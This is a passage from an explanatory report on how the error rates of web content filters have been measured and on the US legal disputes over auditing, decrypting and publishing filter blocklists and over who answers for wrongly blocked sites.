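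Finnell made a plainer error when he measured how much pornography got through. He checked 159 unblocked sites from Westerville, found one that the filter should have blocked, and reported an underblocking rate of 0.6%. The court used a hypothetical example to show why this was too low. If users visit 1,010 sites, ten of them pornographic, and the filter misses two, it has missed 20% of the pornography. Finnell's method would divide the two misses by all the unblocked sites and report 0.2%.

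### What pupils ran into

School logs are harder to get. In April 1998 Michael Sims of the Censorware Project asked the Utah Education Network for the logs of SmartFilter, the filter it ran for 40 school districts. The network refused, and Sims appealed under the state's public-records law. In June the state's records committee ordered the network to release the logs, and the network then deleted all the files Sims had requested, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Filtering logs open in Utah* (1998). The network's director had said earlier that the filter company worried people could work out how its program operated.

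Sims eventually got logs to analyze. Slashdot's *Utah About to Sign Library Filtering Law* summed up the project's finding as one legitimate request blocked every 99 seconds, or about 870 a day. In *Supplemental Testimony of David Burt*, Burt (2000) divided Sims's count of wrong blocks by all the pages accessed and got 0.036%. The two figures are compatible because a statewide school network handles an enormous number of requests. He did the same calculation for two other filters and got 0.073% for Cyber Patrol and 0.019% for Bess. Haselton's figure for Bess in the same year, 27%, was about 1,400 times as high.

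An administrator can use Burt's figure to estimate how often a filter will wrongly block requests overall. Most requests have nothing to do with sex or drugs, so the figure will be tiny for almost any filter, and it is of very little use for estimating how often the filter will wrongly block a pupil looking up contraception.

American journalists have recently returned to public-records requests on a larger scale. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) describes requests to 26 school districts, most of them chosen because they had banned many library books or used a particular filter. Ten released nothing, and nine of those said that disclosure would endanger their cybersecurity. Only eight of the other 16 supplied the addresses of blocked sites. WIRED had similar difficulties when it asked 17 districts for records. According to its *Inside America's School Internet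 Censorship Machine*, Albuquerque gave by far the fullest reply, with 36 gigabytes of logs from January 2022 to August 2023.

The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) reports that filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month across the 16 districts that responded. That count includes blocked advertisements and images within pages, which a pupil might not notice. The logs also did not record who made each request. The reporters learned from the districts that some of the strangest blocks, such as those on the websites of the Centers for Disease Control and the Merriam-Webster dictionary, applied only to guests on the school network. They also checked the blocks in their main examples with districts and pupils.

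The Markup did not calculate an error rate, and many of the blocks it criticized were not errors under the filter's own rules. For example, Missouri's Rockwood School District blocked elementary and middle school pupils from visiting the site of The Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for young LGBTQ people. The district's filter, ContentKeeper, has a "human sexuality" category for such sites, and the district had switched that category on. A study of misclassification would count this block as correct. Pornography was not among the ten most-blocked categories in any district that supplied categories, whereas most of the blocks Finnell reviewed were for sexual material. The settings partly explain the difference, since the schools also blocked games, social media and streaming.

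The choice of standard had an even larger effect in EFF (2003), a study that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, helped to produce. It examined pages on topics that states required schools to teach and found that only 1–3% of the blocked pages met CIPA's criteria for blocking. But filter makers had never promised to block only what the law required. When the study judged N2H2 by the company's own sexual categories, 29 of 34 sampled blocks (85%) were wrong. That result is more damaging, though the sample is very small. For SurfControl, the published analysis reports an error rate of 78% but a count of 87 out of 93, which would be 94%, so that result is best left aside.

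Logs also miss people who have stopped trying to reach blocked sites, such as pupils who switch to their phones. Surveys can include them. In one reported by CalMatters (2025), about 70% of teachers and a similar share of students said that web filters get in the way of assignments, though their answers don't distinguish mistakes from deliberate policy.

### Drawing pages at random

Burt had ended his testimony by asking for a rigorous test on a large sample. The government paid for one a few years later, when it was defending the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), a law that required commercial websites to check users' ages before showing material harmful to minors. The case depended partly on whether filters would protect children just as well. The Department of Justice hired Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley. His study cost more than $1 million, according to *Stark Revelations*,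 and the department had to subpoena data from search companies. Google resisted, and a court ordered it to hand over a sample of its index but no search queries.

In *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, Stark drew random pages from the Google and MSN indexes. He also collected the first ten results for a random sample of searches, taken from about 1.3 billion real searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo, and for 685 of the most popular searches. A separate team opened and classified the pages. Of the 63,105 that worked, 1,382 were adult entertainment and 60,833 had no nudity and no reference to sex. Stark measured overblocking on random samples of this last group, which he called clean.

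The strictest filter, AOL's Mature Teen setting, caught 91% of the adult pages in the two indexes and also blocked almost a quarter of the clean ones. Norton's filter blocked fewer than 2% of the clean pages but missed more than half of the adult ones. The results for AOL changed a great deal with the source of the pages:

| Source of the pages | Adult pages | Clean pages that AOL blocked | Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked |
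|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google's index | 1.1% | 22.6% | 22–23 |
| Results of ordinary searches | 1.7% | 12.5% | 7.6 |
| Results of the most popular searches | 14.1% | 19.6% | 1.1 |

About 96% of the filter's blocks would be wrong for someone who opened random pages from the index, and about 52% for someone who opened the results of the most popular searches. The filter and its setting were the same, but the popular searches returned far more pornography.

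Stark's study is the strongest of these because it sampled pages at random instead of letting the tester choose them. But a page counted as clean only if it made no reference to sex, so the overblocking rates leave out sex education and sexual health, where the Kaiser study had found the most wrong blocks. The rates are probably too low for anyone who needs such pages.

Both sides could use the results. Chris Hansen, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had argued in the CIPA case that filters were too inaccurate for libraries. At the COPA trial, he quoted the government's own expert to show that "filters are more than 90 percent effective", as the Sun Journal reported. The figure was correct for the strictest filter, but Hansen didn't mention the clean pages it also blocked. His two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a parent can switch off a filter at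 home and a library user often can't.

### Why the figures for one filter disagree

Cyber Patrol appears in most of these studies, so it offers the easiest comparison.

| Test of Cyber Patrol | Pages | Errors | As a share of |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Burt, 1998 | Sites he chose as not obscene | 40% | Sites tested |
| Haselton, 2000 | First 1,000 .com domains | 81% | Blocks he could judge |
| Burt, 2000 | Logs | 0.073% | All pages accessed |
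| Biek, 2000 | Tacoma library log | 2% | Blocked pages |
| Finnell, 2001 | Tacoma library log | 6.3% | Blocked sites |
| Stark, 2006 | Google's index | 1.4% | Clean pages |

The studies used different filter versions, settings and judges, but much of their disagreement comes from how common adult pages were among the pages tested. In Stark's sample from Google, Cyber Patrol blocked 1.4% of the clean pages and 69% of the adult ones. Only 1.1% of the pages were adult, so nearly two-thirds of its blocks would have been wrong. That is much closer to Haselton's 81% than to Finnell's 6.3%, even though the filter blocked few of the clean pages. Finnell's rate was low largely because many of the library users whom the filter blocked were looking for pornography. To estimate how a filter will affect its pupils, a school board needs a log from a similar school with similar settings. It also needs a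 test set on the subjects it cares about, since those may be a tiny part of the log.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Filters that classify pages automatically are also harder to test when their decisions are delayed. Edelman's *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch* tested a filter that relied mainly on software rather than human reviewers and returned its results immediately, and estimated that it wrongly omitted at least tens of thousands of pages. Securly's school filter, by contrast, lets the first visit to an unknown site through. A tester who tried a new address only once would record it as allowed, though the request itself might lead the filter to block the site from then on.

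Outsiders have also searched more widely for errors by testing the networks of whole countries. Citizen Lab found that internet providers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates blocked the Salvation Army of Houston and a jazz institute because SmartFilter had classified them as pornography. It later tested lists of addresses on networks that used Netsweeper, a Canadian filter. In Britain, the Open Rights Group's Blocked project let members of the public check addresses against the main internet providers' filters. These projects found wrongly blocked sites that no single tester would have thought to check, but they could test only the addresses that someone had suggested.

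A tester can use a random sample to estimate how many errors remain among the pages it was drawn from, though not very precisely if errors are rare. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 clean pages and the filter blocks none of them. The usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is then 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. At that limit, the filter could still wrongly block two million of the two billion pages that search engines could index, by the court's 2002 figure. The limit applies only to pages in the index from which the tester drew the sample. The court found that search engines together had indexed only about half of the pages they could, and that they could not index most of the web.

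## Did the law let researchers open and publish a blocklist?

A researcher who could read a filter's whole list would find errors that no tester had thought to look for. In the United States, however, the filter's maker could sue that researcher for breach of the software license, copyright infringement, misappropriation of a trade secret, and violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Edelman named these four grounds in *Edelman v. N2H2, Inc* when he explained why he was afraid to decrypt N2H2's list. Two lawsuits raised these legal questions, but neither settled them. The US Copyright Office helped researchers more, with an exemption from part of the DMCA that lasted about six years.

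### Four grounds for a lawsuit

Customers had to accept a license to install N2H2's filter. Edelman's lawyers reproduced the terms in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Beeson, Hansen, Bankston and colleagues, 2002). The license counted the blocklist as part of the software and forbade customers to copy, decrypt or reverse engineer any of it (take it apart to work out how it functions). Customers also had to keep N2H2's confidential information secret for three years, and they needed written permission to use the company's name in publicly posted material connected with the agreement. A broad reading of that last clause might have covered a published audit.

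In the Student Press Law Center's *Researcher studying Internet filtering software challenges federal copyright law* (2002), David Burt, the filtering advocate who was by then N2H2's spokesman, defended the license as valid and standard. Courts were enforcing such terms, and WilmerHale's *Shrink-Wrap Licenses and Reverse Engineering* (2003), a law firm's bulletin, describes two examples. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a court enforced a license that banned commercial use of a compact disc of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies*, a federal appeals court applied the law of Massachusetts, where Edelman lived, and enforced a ban on reverse engineering. A researcher could therefore lose a case for breaking the license even after winning on copyright.

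Some software companies also tried to stop customers from publishing reviews. Network Associates, which made antivirus and firewall programs, told buyers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in January 2003 a state court ruled against the company in *People v. Network Associates*. The court found the notice deceptive because it called the ban one of the "rules and regulations" for using the product, so customers might think the ban was backed by law. The decision helped people who wanted to publish the results of ordinary product tests. But the court based its ruling on the misleading wording, so a clearer ban might have survived, and the decision didn't help researchers whose licenses forbade decryption.

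Copyright was the second threat. It can protect a blocklist as a compilation, because somebody has selected and arranged the entries. A researcher has to copy the program and the list to study them, and copies the list again by publishing it. The main defense is fair use, which allows people to reproduce copyrighted work for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and research. An article that quoted 50 wrong entries would probably have qualified, but it was much less clear that publishing the whole list would.

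A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Taking a product apart to discover a trade secret is traditionally lawful, but N2H2 could argue that customers who had accepted its confidentiality clause had no right to do so. During the trial over library filters, N2H2 persuaded the judges to close the courtroom while an expert described how the company built its list. According to the complaint, the judges decided immediately after hearing the testimony that it did not deserve protection as a trade secret, and they unsealed it.

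The last threat was section 1201 of the DMCA, the anti-circumvention rule. It forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work without the owner's permission, and to make or distribute tools for breaking such locks. An encrypted blocklist appeared to fall under both prohibitions. The law allows some reverse engineering, but only to make programs work together, whereas Edelman wanted to check a list for mistakes.

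### Publishing first: the Cyber Patrol case

Eddy Jansson and Matthew Skala published their program for reading Cyber Patrol's list in March 2000, a few months before the ban on breaking locks took effect. On March 15, Mattel and its subsidiary Microsystems filed suit in Boston against them and the companies that hosted their web pages. The district court issued a temporary restraining order two days later. Microsystems then emailed the order to people who had copied the program to their own websites, known as mirrors, and told them that the files probably violated copyright law (Selya 2000, *Microsystems Software, Inc. v. Scandinavia Online AB*).

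Three of these people were Waldo Jaquith, Lindsay Haisley and Bennett Haselton of Peacefire. Microsystems also subpoenaed them for the identity of everyone who had viewed or downloaded the program from their sites. They took the program down and asked the court to cancel the subpoenas, which it did on March 24. Mirror operators who had only copied a file therefore needed a lawyer within days to protect their visitors' privacy.

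Jansson and Skala settled, and on March 28, 13 days after the suit began, Harrington (2000), in *Microsystems Software, Inc. v. Scandinavia Online AB*, permanently barred them from publishing the program or anything derived from it. The order does not mention the list or their written criticism of it. But according to Times Higher Education, Skala also agreed not to reverse engineer Cyber Patrol again, so the settlement prevented one of the few people able to do such an audit from repeating it.

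Harrington said the case raised the question of whether parents or "the purveyors of pornography" should control what children learn. That described the case poorly, because the dispute was over a program that showed customers what their filter blocked, although the program could also disable the filter.

In *Cyberpatrol suit takes GNU twist*, McCullagh (2000) reported that Mattel said the settlement had given it the rights to the program. But the program's opening lines released it under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone copy and share a program. People who already had copies could argue that Mattel had acquired the rights too late to withdraw that permission. Even if they were right, Mattel could still have argued that the program infringed its copyright in Cyber Patrol, because Jansson and Skala could not give away rights that belonged to Mattel.

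The order also covered anyone acting "in active concert" with Jansson and Skala, and the three mirror operators appealed because they feared it included them. Selya dismissed the appeal in September 2000. Ordinarily only a party to a case may appeal, and the three had argued against the order in the district court without formally joining the case, because they did not want to submit to the court's authority. Selya replied that they could not claim the benefits of being parties after avoiding the risks. He therefore did not rule on what he called the "tangled issues" of copyright and free speech.

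Selya explained that the order did not bind mirror operators who had acted independently of Jansson and Skala. But to find out whether they counted as independent, the operators would have to put the program back online and see whether Mattel tried to have them held in contempt of court.

### Asking first: Edelman v. N2H2

Edelman tried to avoid that problem by asking a court first. In May 2002 he and a colleague asked N2H2 for its list, and a representative refused. On July 20 he bought a copy of the filter, but he declined the on-screen license and did not install the program. Five days later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued N2H2 on his behalf. The Harvard Crimson's *ACLU Defends Law Student* (2002) calls this a preemptive strategy under the Declaratory Judgment Act, which lets a judge rule on someone's rights in a legal dispute.

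Edelman planned to work out how N2H2 protected its blocklist, write a program to decrypt it, and look for wrong entries. Because the list was so large, he would compare it with the unencrypted list of a competing filter, Net Nanny, and concentrate on sites that only one of the two filters blocked. He planned to publish his results with the complete list so that others could check his work, and to distribute the program because N2H2 updated the list often.

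His lawyers asked the court to rule on every legal threat. They wanted it to declare the license terms unenforceable, the copying fair use, and the reverse engineering a proper way to learn a trade secret. They also asked it to find that the DMCA permitted both the decryption and the tool or, if it did not, that applying the law to his research violated the First Amendment. They requested an order barring N2H2 from suing him.

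The hardest part of Edelman's request to defend was publishing the complete list. His own lawyers expected rival filter makers to improve their products with entries from N2H2's list. That would have weakened a fair use argument, because courts consider whether copying harms the market for the original. A request to decrypt the list and publish only the mistakes would have been easier to defend.

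N2H2 asked the court to dismiss the case as hypothetical. In response, the lawyers Beeson and colleagues quoted the company's quarterly report of August 2002, in which N2H2 told investors that it intended "to assert all of our legal rights against Edelman" if he violated the license or its other rights. They also noted that N2H2's motion to dismiss described his plans as illegal. They argued that N2H2 was leaving him to choose between breaking the law at his own risk and giving up the research, and that Congress had passed the Declaratory Judgment Act to spare people that choice.

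Stearns (2003) dismissed *Edelman v. N2H2, Inc* on April 7. A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that has happened or is imminent, and Stearns thought the prospect of a lawsuit rested on Edelman's guess about what N2H2 would do. In a footnote, he wrote that the company had merely affirmed in its financial reports that it intended to defend itself against Edelman's suit. That is hard to reconcile with the passage Edelman's lawyers had quoted, in which N2H2 conditionally threatened to act against him.

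Stearns had better arguments. Edelman had not yet accepted the license or begun the work, so whether N2H2 would ever have a reason to sue depended partly on his choices. Stearns also did not know what Edelman would publish, which could well have decided whether publication was fair use. This objection is weaker for the earlier steps, such as decryption, which the complaint described over several pages.

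The decision left the fair use question open, but Stearns saw no plausible constitutional interest that could outweigh N2H2's right to protect its property from "an invasive and destructive trespass". "Destructive" seems the wrong word, because N2H2's filter would have kept blocking the same sites after Edelman read the list. The ACLU said it was considering its next steps. Edelman had told the court he would not do the research without a ruling in his favor.

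### The exemption for blocklists

Researchers had more success with the Copyright Office. When Congress passed the DMCA, it worried that the ban on breaking digital locks would also prevent lawful uses of copyrighted works. It told the Librarian of Congress to consider exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. People who want an exemption have to prove at each review that they need it. AI researchers turned to the same procedure in 2024.

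The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2000) granted only two exemptions after receiving 235 comments and 129 replies. One was for lists of websites blocked by filtering software. The Office found that reproducing parts of a list to criticize it could be fair use, that filter makers encrypted their lists, and that critics had no other legitimate way to get them. Nobody disputed these points, and no filter maker argued that an exemption would harm its business.

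The record was also thin on error rates. The Office repeated a commenter's claim that filtering programs had an error rate of 76%, but this was very probably Haselton's figure for student pages blocked by I-Gear, not a rate for filters in general. The evidence also included the injunction against Jansson and Skala, as a sign that critics faced real legal trouble.

The makers did object in 2003, arguing that the exemption would undermine their products and that researchers could learn enough from the makers' lookup pages. Peters (2003), in *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights in RM 2002-4*, rejected both arguments and relied mainly on evidence from Seth Finkelstein, who had no lawyer. James Tyre demonstrated at a hearing how limited the alternatives were.

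Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights, acknowledged that very few people had the skill or motivation to decrypt a list, but she thought this favored the exemption. Those few could report what they found, which could benefit everyone else, and so few decryptions were unlikely to hurt the filter makers. A filter might lose customers if a researcher exposed its flaws, but she did not treat this as a harm that copyright law should prevent, just as the law does not protect a play from a bad review.

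She also thought the Supreme Court had made the exemption more important. In June 2003 the Court had upheld the Children's Internet Protection Act, partly because library users could ask the library to switch off the filter. Users needed to know a filter's weaknesses to decide whether to ask.

Peters was a little too dismissive of methods other than decryption. She contrasted reading millions of entries with "querying about one hundred URLs", but Edelman had already tested 500,000 addresses without decrypting anything. Her argument is stronger for structural faults such as N2H2's hidden category.

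The new exemption excluded lists used exclusively to protect computers from damage, such as those in antivirus programs and firewalls, and lists used exclusively to block email, such as those in spam filters. Peters doubted that the old wording had endangered such products, but she excluded their lists as a precaution. She also broadened the exemption to cover numerical internet addresses and individual pages as well as whole websites. Companies that bundled filters with security software complained that opening one list could expose the rest of the bundle. Peters replied that they could put separate locks on the different parts.

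### Why the Office refused in 2006

Three years later, supporters asked for the same exemption. They argued that it had done no harm, that nothing had changed, and that more people were using filters. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2006) rejected the request because supporters had made "no attempt to make any factual showing whatsoever". The record did not show how large the problem was then, and it contained no evidence that anyone had used the exemption since 2003 or was likely to in the next three years.

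The supporters would not have needed much evidence. In the same decision, the Office renewed an exemption that helped blind people use e-books, though its supporters had examined only five titles. The Office called this evidence "a minimal showing at best" but accepted it, partly because nobody had objected. A comparable case for blocklists might have included a few current filters whose makers refused to disclose their lists, examples of errors that testers had missed, and a researcher who intended to decrypt a list. Finkelstein had supplied most of this in 2003, but by 2006 he had given up decrypting lists.

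The Office took lack of use as a sign that the exemption was unnecessary, though not as enough on its own to reject it. The emphasis had changed since 2003, when Peters saw limited use as a reason not to worry about harm. The Office also ignored the possibility that researchers had left the exemption unused because it protected them against so little.

### Permission to open the list, but not to share the tool

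Congress had let the Librarian grant exemptions from the ban on breaking locks, but not from the ban on making and distributing tools to break them. In practice, nobody can read an encrypted list of several million entries without a program, so Edelman's lawyers argued in the complaint that the exemption would be "meaningless" if he could not develop a tool.

That may overstate the problem for someone who wrote a program and never gave it to anybody. The law forbids people to "manufacture" a tool, which could cover a program written for private use, but the filter's maker would have had trouble learning that such a program existed. The gap mattered much more for everyone else. The DMCA let a library director open the list to check her library's filter, but nobody could lawfully give her a program to do it. For the same reason, other researchers could not simply rerun an auditor's program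 to check the results or use it on the next version of the list.

The exemption also gave no protection against contract or trade secret claims, and the DMCA lets nobody use such an exemption as a defense against any other copyright claim. The table shows what this meant for a researcher while the exemption was in force.

| What the researcher did | Main legal risks | Protection from the exemption |
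|---|---|---|
| Opened the encrypted list | Ban on breaking locks; license | From the ban on breaking locks, if the use was lawful under copyright |
| Wrote a program to open it | Ban on tools; license | None |
| Gave the program to others | Ban on tools; copyright; license | None |
| Published some wrong entries | License; trade secret | None, though fair use probably answered a copyright claim |
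| Published the whole list | Copyright; trade secret; license | None |

Jansson and Skala would have gained little from the exemption announced in October 2000, since the order against them was about publishing a program. Some of their supporters may have hoped for more. Within days of the announcement, three American websites put the Cyber Patrol program back online, according to *Microsystems Software, Inc. v. Scandinavia Online, et al. the Cyber Patrol Case*, a timeline kept by the privacy group EPIC. The timeline, last updated in 2002, lists no further lawsuit. Mattel had sold Cyber Patrol by then, and the new owner may have decided that suing was not worth the trouble, but that would not have made sharing the program lawful.

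The exemption probably enabled very little auditing. The large studies of those years, including the Kaiser study and Stark's, did not need it because the investigators never opened a list. In 2002, while the exemption was in force, Finkelstein still thought it too risky to publish a decrypted list, and Edelman would not start without a court's permission even though the ACLU was representing him. The exemption most clearly helped Finkelstein, who could read lists on his own computer and report examples with one fewer reason to fear a lawsuit.

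## Who answers for a wrongly blocked site?

The owner of a wrongly blocked site, or a reader who wants the page, has to persuade or force the filter's maker or deployer to act. In the United States, public libraries and schools have had to defend their filters in court, and some have lost. Filter makers have mostly avoided liability because a federal law protects them.

### Suing the maker

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, also protects filter makers. Under subsection (c)(2)(B), a company is not liable for providing "the technical means to restrict access" to material that it or its customer considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

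Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libelous post because it screened its message boards. A service that screened nothing would have been safer, so companies had a reason not to filter. The ruling concerned material that a filter had missed, but the immunity Congress wrote also covers wrong blocks.

The leading decision is *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's security software classified the program as adware and blocked it. Zango sought an injunction and sued over several alleged business wrongs, but lost on every claim. The court held that a filter maker qualifies for immunity if its customers can connect to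 its servers, for instance to fetch updates. Nearly every modern web filter works that way.

Zango also wanted the court to require good faith from providers of filtering tools. The law requires it of those who restrict access to material themselves, but the subsection on filtering tools does not mention it. The court did not decide whether that subsection implies the requirement, because Zango had raised the point too late.

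In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that a filter maker has no immunity when it blocks something in order to hurt a competitor. In late 2016 the security company Malwarebytes had widened its definition of "potentially unwanted programs" to include ones that users did not seem to like, and immediately began flagging two programs sold by its competitor Enigma. Neither company had flagged the other's software in the previous eight years. Judge Rawlinson dissented because the statute makes no exception for competitors. The text supports her reading, but the majority could point to the goals Congress listed in the statute, which include a competitive market and more control for users.

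This exception won't help most site owners. A Quaker group or a sex-education site does not compete with the company that blocks it, and the judges refused to limit "otherwise objectionable" to sexual or violent material.

Enigma still had to show that Malwarebytes had said something false. In 2023 the appeals court held that calling a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat" could be a false statement of fact, but that "potentially unwanted program" was only an opinion, as the law professor Tushnet explains in *The fact/opinion divide* (2023). In June 2024, more than seven years after Enigma sued, a federal judge in the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024). Malwarebytes had argued that its labels could not mislead a reasonable customer because it published its definitions and criteria. Enigma alleged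 that hundreds of its users had complained after seeing the labels, and the judge rejected Malwarebytes' argument, Tushnet reports in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024). On this reasoning, a maker that publishes its criteria can still be liable for a particular false label.

A clinic whose site a filter classifies as pornography could also argue that the label is a false statement of fact. But section 230 immunity would probably defeat its claim, since Enigma avoided that immunity only by alleging an anticompetitive motive.

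In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, Goldman attacks the 2024 ruling as further damage to internet law from a case he hates. The immunity does have a good justification, because security companies have to label dubious programs quickly, and the companies with the most reason to sue may be ones like Zango, which settled a federal investigation into its allegedly deceptive practices in 2006. But the law gives the same protection to a filter maker that classifies a support group's site as pornography and never checks.

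### Suing the library or school

The First Amendment restricts public bodies, so a site owner can sometimes sue a public library or school even though the filter's maker is immune. Loudoun County's library in Virginia lost such a case in 1998. Log-On Data, which made the library's filter, X-Stop, had refused to give the library its criteria, and the library had never seen the list of blocked sites. Its staff had reviewed about 172 of the roughly 80,000 sites on it. Testimony also showed that the company did not and could not apply a legal test of obscenity, despite its marketers' claims.

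In *Mainstream Loudoun v. Bd. of Trustees of Loudoun* (1998), Judge Leonie Brinkema of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia wrote that a public body "cannot avoid its constitutional obligation by contracting out its decisionmaking". She permanently barred the library from enforcing its filtering policy. The library had claimed immunity under section 230 as a user of filtering software, but she held that the law protected it only from damages, not from an order to stop.

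The library had unblocked three of the plaintiffs' sites and argued that their owners no longer had anything to sue about. Brinkema replied that a library could then avoid every lawsuit by unblocking the sites of whoever sued and leaving the others blocked. She was also unimpressed that the library had granted all 11 requests to unblock a site. Readers had to give their name and a reason in writing, and the library had no deadline for deciding and did not tell them the outcome. One reader said he had been too intimidated to ask.

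In *United States v. American Library Association, Inc.* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld CIPA, the library filtering law, although the trial court had found that filters wrongly blocked thousands of pages. Four justices reasoned that overblocking was not a serious concern because library users could easily ask to have the filter switched off. Justices Kennedy and Breyer, who supplied the other two votes, also relied on this. Kennedy left room for a later lawsuit if a library could not unblock pages or substantially burdened adult readers in some other way.

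The four justices also compared filtering to a library's choice of books. David Burt, the Loudoun library's own expert, had rejected that comparison in 1998 because a filter actively excludes material, while a library that does not buy a book excludes it only passively. The justices answered that no library could review the whole internet page by page. That is true, but a library also cannot review page by page what its filter's maker has excluded.

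CIPA lets libraries turn off the filter for a reader but does not require them to, and under one of its two funding programs they may do so only for adults. The Court's solution therefore works best for an adult who notices a block, suspects it is a mistake and is willing to ask, but it does little for a site owner whose visitors give up without asking.

N2H2, a maker of filters at issue in the case, intervened only to keep certain exhibits and depositions confidential, according to the Justice Department's *Jurisdictional Statement*.

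A school district in Camdenton, Missouri, learned that granting requests to unblock sites is not always enough. It used a free list called URL Blacklist, which had taken sites from DMOZ, a web directory compiled by volunteers. DMOZ had one section for sexuality and another for gay, lesbian and bisexual topics. URL Blacklist's "sexuality" category, which the district blocked, included over 99% of the sites in each section. Sites hostile to gay people were generally under "religion", which the district left open. The plaintiffs, four organizations and a student, found 41 blocked sites that supported gay people. None of the five other school filters tested blocked any of those sites.

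In *Parents, Families, and Friends of Lesbians and Gays v. Camdenton* (2012), Judge Nanette Laughrey of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri gave the school district 30 days to stop using its filter as configured. The district had received about 2,000 unblocking requests over five or six years, responded within a day, and granted about 80% of them. But Laughrey held that the procedure burdened only one side of a debate. The request form also encouraged pupils to enter a username based on their real name, and the student plaintiff feared that a request would expose her to more taunting. The 80% figure is not very reassuring anyway, because it means the district's staff disagreed with most of the challenged blocks.

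The ACLU had told the district about the problem in two letters, but the district unblocked only the four sites they named. Laughrey treated the district's decision to keep the filter after these warnings as evidence that the district itself intended to discriminate. This is probably the most useful part of the case for auditors, because a deployer that has received their findings can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem.

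She also relied on a test of 500 sexually explicit sites, in which URL Blacklist missed over 30% and a competing filter, CIPAFilter, missed 3.2%. CIPAFilter's developer ran the test, so it was not independent. But there was other evidence of intent, including a school board member's stated concern about pupils reading that "it's okay to be gay".

ADF, a Christian legal organization that supported the district, argued that schools have broad authority over what pupils can read online. Laughrey's preliminary order left much of that authority in place. She wrote that she would have applied the Supreme Court's more lenient standard if the district had blocked everything about gay people, including hostile sites. By that reasoning, Missouri's Rockwood district, which The Markup later found blocking The Trevor Project, might have a defense if it also blocked sites with the opposing view.

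Readers have even less recourse against a private employer or school. The First Amendment does not bind private parties, and section 230 protects people who use filters in good faith as well as those who make them.

### Asking the maker

The easiest remedy is to ask the filter's maker to correct its list. Most filter companies have a web page for reporting wrong blocks, according to the ACLU's *Don't Filter Me* (2012). But the site's owner has to know about the block first, and the notice appears on the reader's screen, not the owner's. Zango found out because its users complained. Owners can also check their sites on makers' look-up pages, but they would have to check every maker's page, and the pages can be wrong, as Cyber Patrol's was in 2000.

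URL Blacklist had no listed phone number or physical address, and its creator went by the name "Dr. Guardian". The ACLU couldn't reach anyone there to complain.

Public-records requests work only against public deployers, and press exposure usually frees only the sites that journalists name.

The ACLU had more success when it challenged whole categories. It began a campaign in February 2011 after deciding that dealing with one district at a time was like playing "whack-a-mole". Several makers had categories for nonsexual sites about gay and transgender people, and many schools had blocked them in the belief that they contained pornography. Most of the districts switched the categories off once the ACLU explained what was in them. It then approached the makers, with these results:

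| Maker | Category | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed | "education.lifestyles" | Removed it |
| Fortiguard | "homosexuality" | Removed it |
| M86 | "lifestyles" | Renamed it, broadened its description and agreed to review its contents |
| Blue Coat | "LGBT" | Kept it, but stated that schools did not need to block it |
| Websense | "gay or lesbian or bisexual interest" | Kept it, but stated that schools did not need to block it |

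Outsiders could bring about these changes without decrypting anything because customers could see the category names. A campaign like this would have missed a hidden category such as N2H2's "LOOPHOLE".

### Does competition discipline filter makers?

In *Zango*, the Ninth Circuit observed that customers who disliked Kaspersky's software could uninstall it and buy something less restrictive. Susan Getgood had made a similar argument about Cyber Patrol. Judge Fisher, who agreed with the result in *Zango*, objected that people who do not know a filter is blocking something have no reason to switch and would not alert the blocked company. Kaspersky conceded that a maker would be immune even if its product gave no warning of a block.

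People blocked by school and library filters are usually not the filter company's customers. The school chooses the filter, and neither the pupil nor the site owner can switch to another. Schools also have stronger reasons to worry about underblocking than overblocking, since a pupil who can't open a health site may just try another one, but angry parents may complain to the school board if their child finds pornography.

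Some customers want blocks that others consider mistakes. At a public meeting in Camdenton, all 13 residents who spoke supported the district's position on its filter. Websense told the ACLU that it was keeping its category because private customers might want to block it. Competition gives filter makers good reason to serve such customers.

Filter vendors can profit from wrong blocks. In Goldman's description of Malwarebytes's business, a free trial that reports more threats scares more people into paying for the full version, and labeling competitors as threats may also help sales.

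A lawsuit against a deployer can change a maker's product, but only if the deployer is a public body and somebody can afford to sue it. After the suit against Camdenton, URL Blacklist removed thousands of nonsexual sites from its "sexuality" category, even though the ACLU had not sued it. The change helped pupils in every district that used the list. Camdenton paid the ACLU $125,000 for its costs and lawyers' fees. After the Loudoun ruling, OC Weekly's *X-Stopped* suggested that Log-On Data might have lost a chunk of its market, although it was not a defendant either.

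Buyers could also ask for more before they sign. Barbara Stripling, who directed New York City's school library services, testified in the Camdenton case that a filter should have clear criteria, come with the names and qualifications of the people who sort the sites, and treat viewpoints neutrally. A school system could write these requirements into its contract, along with a deadline for appeals and a right to inspect the blocklist. A small district would have little leverage by itself, but about a thousand districts were using CIPAFilter, and a large group of them buying together could probably get such terms.

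## What happens when an independent body may inspect a secret list?

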